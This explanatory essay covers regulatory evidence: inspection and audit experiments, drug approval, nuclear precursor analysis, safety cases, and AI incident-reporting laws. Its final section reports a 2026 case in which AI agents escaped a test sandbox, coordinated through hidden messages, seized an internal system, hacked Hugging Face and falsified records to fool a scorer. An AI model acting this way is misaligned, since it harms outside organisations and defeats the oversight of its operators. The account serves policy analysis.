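The experiments support the claim that an inspection makes a workplace somewhat safer for several years. At very dangerous American workplaces, it probably reduces serious injuries by between 4% and 9%. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for Lancashire in the 1830s, where inspectors had far more mills to cover and employers often broke the basic rules openly. But the experiments do show that inspections can cause improvements that would not have happened otherwise.

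### Which workplaces to visit

Random selection is useful for research but may be a poor way to decide which workplaces to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at randomly chosen industrial plants. Compliance improved only slightly, because the extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

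When the regulator used its own judgement, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to pollute most could receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a mathematical model of these choices. In simulations with the model, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That result depends on the model being right, whereas the small effect of the extra visits was measured directly in the experiment.

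The regulator did this well with poor information about pollution at individual plants, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. This gives some support to Bartrip and Fenn's defence of discretion, since an inspector with few staff can achieve a great deal if he knows which plants to visit. But discretion also lets an official visit one plant ten times and leave another alone, and Webster's favouritism in Horner's district shows what he might ask for in return.

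In the United States, Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest reduction. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many, and that rule makes it easier to explain to employers why they are being inspected. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they urged OSHA to adopt such methods.

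### Who pays the auditor

Governments often rely on private auditors to check companies, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat has used such audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them because ordinary inspections had failed to control pollution. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its emissions and reports to the regulator. The rules limit how many plants a team can audit and for how many years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their licences.

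These safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which at most plants was less than the cost of taking all the required measurements. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen at random. It had four parts:

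- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace him.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below the standard, which would attract less attention than a violation. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported violations at 7% of plants when the true figure was 59%.

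The new arrangement, in which a central pool paid the auditors, made a false report of compliance 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring better people.

Better evidence then led the plants to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, even though the pollution standards stayed the same. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread, so the drop was modest but clear. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

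Because every plant in the trial got all four changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. A regulator that copied only the central payment might see little improvement, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and nobody checking his work could skip the plant visit. The second year offers some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but the trial did not randomize that change separately.

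British factory law made part of this change in 1844, when inspectors gained the power to appoint the surgeons who certified children's ages. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the reform was sound but would have worked better if someone had regularly rechecked a sample of the certificates.

### What publicity adds

A prosecution or fine can also influence employers who never appear in court. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever its penalties against a workplace passed a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above the threshold are probably much like those just below it, except that they get a press release. If neighbouring workplaces behave very differently on either side of the threshold, the publicity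 is the likely cause.

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. That drop was larger than the 48% reduction an ordinary inspection produces at the inspected workplace. The effect weakened with distance. Within 50 kilometres, it was 75% of the effect of inspecting each workplace, according to Johnson (2022). Injuries at other workplaces also fell.

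Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. He told Safety+Health, a magazine for safety managers, that the figure depends on assumptions, including that inspectors later visit about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles. In an area with few such workplaces, one press release would replace far fewer inspections. Publicity could not replace inspection altogether, because an inspector has to find the violations first.

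The effect depended on whether workers could use the information. Employers improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, and they improved more where local newspapers were healthy. This is probably because workers can cite bad publicity when they demand changes, and a union gives them the power to insist. Similarly, organised miners in the British coalfields supported inspectors and pressed for more of them.

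If publicity about a visit to one factory makes its neighbours more careful, other studies that compare inspected factories with uninspected ones nearby will underestimate the effect of inspection. The uninspected mills at Lees in 1825 might have kept shorter hours because their owners had heard about the inspection at Oldham. Levine acknowledged that his California study could not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces.

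### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Levine estimated that a random inspection in California saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Compensation claims averaged $25,253 a year at the firms he studied, and he assumed that inspection cut these by 26%. He added $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production and training replacements, for every dollar of claims. The $2 to $5 range came from an insurer's survey of business executives, which is weak evidence for an assumption that raises the estimate three- to sixfold.

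The smaller estimate for the number of injuries gives a more cautious result, as Levine recognised.

| Assumed reduction | Savings in claims over five years | Savings including indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, from the cost of claims | $33,000 | $98,000 to $197,000 |
| 9.4%, from the number of injuries | $12,000 | $36,000 to $71,000 |

Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA in the federal programme. On the federal estimates, OSHA spent about $1,400 to $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented. That is a low cost, but it excludes what employers spent on guards, training and repairs.

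The California study found no sign of these costs, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule them out. The effect on sales could have been anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. Levine put the total benefit to society at very roughly $47,000 a year for each inspected firm, or about 2% of its payroll. A compliance cost that size would not have shown up in the sales figures. The employment estimate was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 0.5% unlikely, so the evidence against job losses is stronger than the evidence against other costs.

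Levine also suggested that American workplace inspections might prevent as much as $22 billion in costs a year, though he called this estimate very rough. About half of those inspections follow accidents or complaints, and other agencies carry out most of them. The estimate also assumes that inspections at ordinary workplaces would do as much good as those at unusually dangerous ones.

No comparable calculation exists for the first factory inspectors. Their salaries are known, but nobody measured how many hours of illegal work they prevented, and a child's free evening has no obvious monetary value. Mill owners at the time gave many estimates of the cost of shorter hours, but Toms and Shepherd's work gives good reason not to take those estimates at face value.

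### Whether inspection speeds up new law

None of the experiments measured how long a legislature took to act. To test that directly, a government would have to assign inspectors to some trades but not others, then wait to see which trades got better laws. Flaws in the British Factory Acts took ten years or more to fix, so such an experiment would outlast most governments and nearly all research grants. The historical evidence is therefore the best available, and it consists of a few cases in which politics, disasters and the inspectors' reports all played a part.

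If Marvel is right that some manufacturers expected inspectors to weaken their competitors, their support may have helped the Act of 1833 through Parliament. The decision lag would then have been shorter because these owners acted out of self-interest, not because evidence of harm had persuaded them.

The Gujarat audits suggest how bad evidence can put an existing rule at risk. Industry went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator was not following up the reports. The regulator ignored them because they were unreliable, and they were unreliable largely because the plants paid for them. The High Court kept the requirement. However, a legislature that saw only those reports would have had little reason to tighten the limits, since nearly every plant appeared to obey them.

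The modern experiments measure the enforcement lag. In both countries the safety or pollution rules had existed for years, and the experiments tested ways of making people follow them. India passed its Air Act in 1981, but about three decades later more than half of the plants in the audit experiment still exceeded the particulate limit.

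## Evidence of danger before any harm has occurred

Factory inspectors usually started from harm that had already occurred, such as an exhausted child or a worker caught on a shaft. Twentieth-century regulators also had to judge drugs, nuclear reactors and oil platforms before anyone was hurt, because one bad decision could kill hundreds of people. They relied on tests, design reviews, near misses and the developer's written argument that a system was safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defends this broad view of evidence, which includes modelling and deliberate attempts to make a system fail as well as observed harm.

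British railway inspectors had examined new lines before opening since the 1840s. Later regimes went further by shifting the burden of proof. A factory inspector had to prove that an owner had broken a rule, whereas a drug company must prove that its product is safe, and the regulator can refuse it for lack of proof. If this works, there is no regulatory lag, because an enforced rule exists before the first harm. But governments adopted the strict form of each regime described here only after a disaster or near-disaster.

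### Drugs before sale

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died that September and October, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was lethal, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

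The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find Massengill's elixir. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. If people had drunk the whole batch and died at the same rate as those who drank the missing six gallons, it would have killed roughly 4,000. The FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which made the label false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

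According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years when the deaths helped push it through in June 1938. Companies now had to send the agency evidence that a new drug was safe. But the Act let them start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains. A reviewer who missed the deadline therefore let the drug through. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that when Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA, she was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers handling all the applications.

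One application Kelsey reviewed was for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. She did not necessarily think it was dangerous, but the evidence from the manufacturer, Merrell, was more anecdotal than clinical. At the end of the 60 days she asked for better evidence, and she kept rejecting what Merrell sent, although the delay annoyed its representative. About a year later, according to the FDA, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

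Thousands of children in other countries were born with missing or shortened limbs, compared with 17 affected children in the United States. Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but patients still received it because a gap in the law had let Merrell give the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drugs since 1959, mainly about prices and misleading advertising. After thalidomide, he added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and Congress passed his bill unanimously in October 1962. Companies could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. They also had to prove in well-controlled clinical studies that the drug worked, and to report serious side effects after it went on sale.

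### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try it n times without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and so:

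p ≈ 3/n

Running n trials without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials alone cannot show that.

A product that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail three times in every 10,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, that would be 300 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day in a million uses |
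|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even these limits hold only if the tests resemble real use. If testers try each of 100 situations 100 times, they have 10,000 results but may have learned little more than they would from 100 independent tests. The limit on the failure rate could then be close to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

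Situations missing from the tests are a worse problem. If one use in a thousand involves a situation the testers never tried, and the product always fails in it, there will be 1,000 failures a day, more than three times the supposed maximum. More tests of the same kind will never reveal the problem. Thalidomide had a flaw like this. A trial on a million people would have found no birth defects if none of them was pregnant.

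### Nuclear licences and resident inspectors

Nobody can measure how often a reactor design melts down by running thousands of copies, so American licensing relies on design review. Traditionally, a company first submitted a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, and later a final analysis to get an operating licence. It had to show that the reactor would survive a set of imagined accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. A design can pass this review and still be vulnerable to an accident that nobody examined closely. Before 1979, reviewers paid much more attention to large pipe breaks than to small leaks.

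Design review also cannot show how people will run a plant. According to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites. In a trial that began in 1974, two inspectors based near the plants covered four sites between them. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and began assigning inspectors to twenty sites the next year.

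The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the NRC to greatly expand the programme. It decided to have one resident inspector per reactor at sites with more than one reactor. By 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating plant site, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts.

Resident inspectors read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They live nearby, so a plant cannot prepare for their visit as some mills did for Horner's. But they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC therefore limits them to seven years at any one plant, discourages them from attending social events with its employees, and makes them disclose existing relationships.

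Constant presence did not prevent corrosion from damaging the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for several years before anyone discovered it in March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016) notes that, on the same day in April, the NRC announced Davis-Besse's rating as a top performer and reported how far the corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins.

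### What near misses add

Three Mile Island had a clear precursor, also at Davis-Besse. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and stopped the pumps that were replacing the water, but recovered in time. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes how Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, responded. In November, Joe Kelly, an engineer, suggested that the company warn its customers. A colleague in the department responsible for operator training replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, the head of emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978, but a year later the company still had not clearly warned its customers. Then a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. Operators there also cut back the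 cooling water, and much of the core melted.

A review group had already recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors systematically. In the summer after the accident, the agency set up a programme to do so, and it published its first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

Precursors are useful because they are much more common than accidents. For any one route to an accident:

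accident rate = frequency of the precursor × chance that the precursor leads to an accident

Suppose 100 reactors have run for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, without an accident. Under the 3/n rule, the accident rate could be as high as 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one accident every three years across the 100 reactors. Now suppose that a valve stuck open 20 times in the same period, and that engineers estimate a one in 1,000 chance of a stuck valve leading to an accident. The estimated rate of accidents from stuck valves is 0.02 × 0.001, or one per 50,000 reactor-years. Adding the estimates for the other routes to an accident gives the total estimated rate.

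The improvement depends on knowing how reliable the remaining safeguards are. Twenty stuck valves without an accident show only that the chance of a stuck valve leading to an accident is probably below 14%. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.14 gives 0.0028, almost exactly the limit we started with. To justify a figure as low as one in 1,000, engineers need separate evidence, such as thousands of tests of the emergency pumps.

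They must also be sure that the safeguards fail independently. If each of three pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million attempts only if their failures have no common cause. In June 1973, none of the three emergency feedwater pumps at Turkey Point in Florida started automatically, because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. The operators had to start them by hand.

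NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts use a mathematical model of the plant to assess real events. They mark the failed equipment as unavailable and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. An event normally counts as a precursor if this chance, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The plant's owner has 30 days to comment on the analysis.

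Analysts estimated the probability that each significant precursor on the NRC's list would have led to core damage. From January 1974 until the accident at Three Mile Island, these probabilities add up to about 0.9. American reactors would therefore be expected to have had about one core-damage accident in just over five years, and they had one. From 1980 to 2024 the total is about 0.06. The comparison probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because analysts made the early estimates after the accident and have since changed their models.

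Two events account for most of the early total. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. It puts the chance at 30% for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where faulty instruments misled the operators. For the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the chance was only one in 1,000, although the same failure recurred at Three Mile Island. Regulators should therefore also look at what an event reveals, such as a misunderstanding that operators at several plants may share, even if it did little damage the first time.

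### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and put a temporary cover over the opening. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Flammable vapour leaked out and exploded. The platform had a permit system to prevent such mistakes, but a worker's death the year before had exposed its weaknesses.

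A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. Inspectors had checked the platform against detailed rules on equipment, and they worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. In 1990 Cullen recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and requiring a safety case for each platform. Regulations had required something similar for large chemical works since the 1980s.

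Under the regulations of 1992, the process had these main steps:

1. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak or a collision with a ship.
2. It estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it could kill.
3. It shows that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.
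4. It describes who is responsible for each safeguard, and how people would find shelter and escape.
5. The regulator accepts the case or sends it back. The platform cannot operate without an accepted case.
6. Inspectors visit to check that the platform matches the document, and the operator revises the case when something important changes.

The operator knows its own platform better than anyone who writes general rules. Piper Alpha's operator would have had to explain how the crew could survive if the gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms burst, as they did on the night of the disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that researchers now recommend a similar approach for AI, in which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

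British waters have had no platform fire on that scale in the three decades since the regulations took effect. That is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule, it could still be consistent with a true rate of one such fire every ten years. The stronger argument for safety cases is that they deal with specific weaknesses Cullen found.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. In his 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe, a design flaw that had existed for decades. The company had left about 40% of the hazards in the safety case "open"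 and another 30% "unclassified".

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. People therefore treated the safety case as a document they had to produce rather than a search for hazards. This was a mistake because, by the 3/n rule, a long record without a fire puts an upper limit on the rate of fires but does not rule out a dangerous flaw. There had also been a precursor in 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod.

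Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, because he thought a competent one would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having people who knew the aircraft do more of the work. Those changes would probably help, but they do not fully answer a more basic objection from the American engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence to the contrary.

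One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous, and to require the author of the safety case to respond. The team would need real independence, since BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, that failed to stop that work. The Gujarat audit experiment suggests that the regulator should choose the team and recheck a sample of its work.

### Delay, cost and false alarms

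Strict approval can also harm people by delaying useful products. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, without keeping out many ineffective ones. His critics replied that the number had been falling before 1962, and that new drugs had become rarer in Britain too. Peltzman's objection is still serious, because records of regulators' mistakes seldom include patients who died waiting for a drug. The harm done by a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. Americans lost very little by waiting for thalidomide because they already had other sedatives, but many people may die if the only treatment for a fatal disease is delayed.

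False alarms are another problem, especially if dangerous products are rare. Suppose 10 products out of 1,000 are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If a regulator banned every product the test flagged, more than nine in ten of the banned products would be safe.

The usual response to an alarm is to look more closely. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how this works at the NRC. American nuclear plants sent in 165 event reports in 2024. A first screening removed 141, so most false alarms needed only a brief review. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection identified one more.

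Pressure to reduce the cost of nuclear regulation has grown since Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 and President Trump issued an executive order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports on a 553-page proposal to change how the agency licenses reactors. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes that, with related measures, will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, from 2,012 a year at a typical site to about 1,250, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors.

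The staff cited a decline in precursors to justify the cut. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) states that the number of precursors each year has fallen by about 60% since 2000. But Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate between 2015 and 2024, so most of the decline probably happened before 2015. Counting precursors also weights them all equally, although two events accounted for about 65% of the total risk from the decade's 74 precursors.

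Inspection may also be one reason precursors became rarer, in which case reducing it could make them more common again. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 involved inspection findings, although the plants had reported most of the events themselves. The exception was the failure of an emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which had issued no event report for it.

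With fewer inspection hours, the NRC may find fewer precursors even if plants become no safer. It will also document fewer findings of very low significance because it has changed the threshold. Emergency shutdowns are a better check because they are hard to hide. Since 2020 there have been about half as many a year as in the early 2000s, but NRC staff noted a slight rise in the most recent figures.

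## AI incident reports and the laws that require them

By December 2026 the European Union and California required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois were about to do the same. That year AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. California officials said the best-known case, the July breach of the company Hugging Face, did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The threshold mainly covered deaths, injuries and very large losses, and the breach caused none of these.

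### What the laws require

California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in 2025. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that governments risk locking in bad policies if they regulate AI early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about risks, which officials can then check.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
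|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Such developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents" |
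| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new state office | The EU's AI Office |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the state office | No duty to publish |
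| Investigation | No independent investigation required | No independent investigation required | None required, but the AI Office can demand documents and access to models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

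- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

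A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York and Illinois use essentially California's definition of catastrophic risk, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

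Under the British Act of 1844, a mill had to report an accident if the injured worker could not return to work the next morning, which anyone with the mill's attendance book could check. That test was much simpler than deciding whether an event shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which takes judgement. The developer makes that judgement first, and it would rather not report.

The EU's definition is broader, covering death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, adds reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has also issued non-binding guidance that serious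 incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, as Tech Policy Press points out. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office usually starts by demanding information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

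No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned a senior defence official to design a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that three federal agencies published days later. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also invites reports of near misses. The definition would cover most of the incidents of 2026, but the guidance is voluntary. In Australia, the news site Information Age reported in November that the government was planning tougher AI rules after an OpenAI agent breached a public health portal.

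### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on a closed environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet. They could install software only through an internal store called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence:

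- **8–13 May:** During training, an agent tries to get online through Artifactory and fails. Other agents begin leaving files there as messages to one another.
- **26 May:** By now agents have reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and the forbidden access.
- **27 June:** A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that it does not have to stop.
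- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashes, staff discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and add protections.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity testing resumes.
- **8 July:** Agents get online again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked.
- **19 July:** Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate.
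- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company's own security team stopped the attack and made it public five days after it began. The programmer Willison records that Hugging Face did not know at that point which model was responsible. OpenAI worked out the connection when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

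A legal reporting deadline would have made little difference to this disclosure, because such deadlines generally run from discovery and OpenAI disclosed its role one day after discovering it. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff saw warning signs but did not understand them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of an internal system. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in, while California's 15-day deadline would have allowed until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had read it at once and had the power to halt the tests.

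### Who investigated the breach

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). It also let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that July and left more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

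In July OpenAI said that the models had carried out the attack to obtain the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. A developer that believed OpenAI's explanation might have responded only by hiding the answers better.

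The investigation covered only the dates OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the incidents in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work, although METR said that any important removals were disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

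Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed everything even after both reports came out.

### Why it fell below California's threshold

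State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Act's wording largely supports them. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third kinds of critical safety incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the second.

The fourth kind, deception by a model, is harder to rule out. The agents had got around OpenAI's network controls, and METR found that some had falsified parts of their own records. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not to make models deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. But officials could reasonably conclude that the event did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

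State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request came only five weeks after the breach became public. It does not show that OpenAI would accept any particular new duty.

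### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably fell outside the rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, from a model family OpenAI was already selling, also took part, which weakens the case for an exemption.

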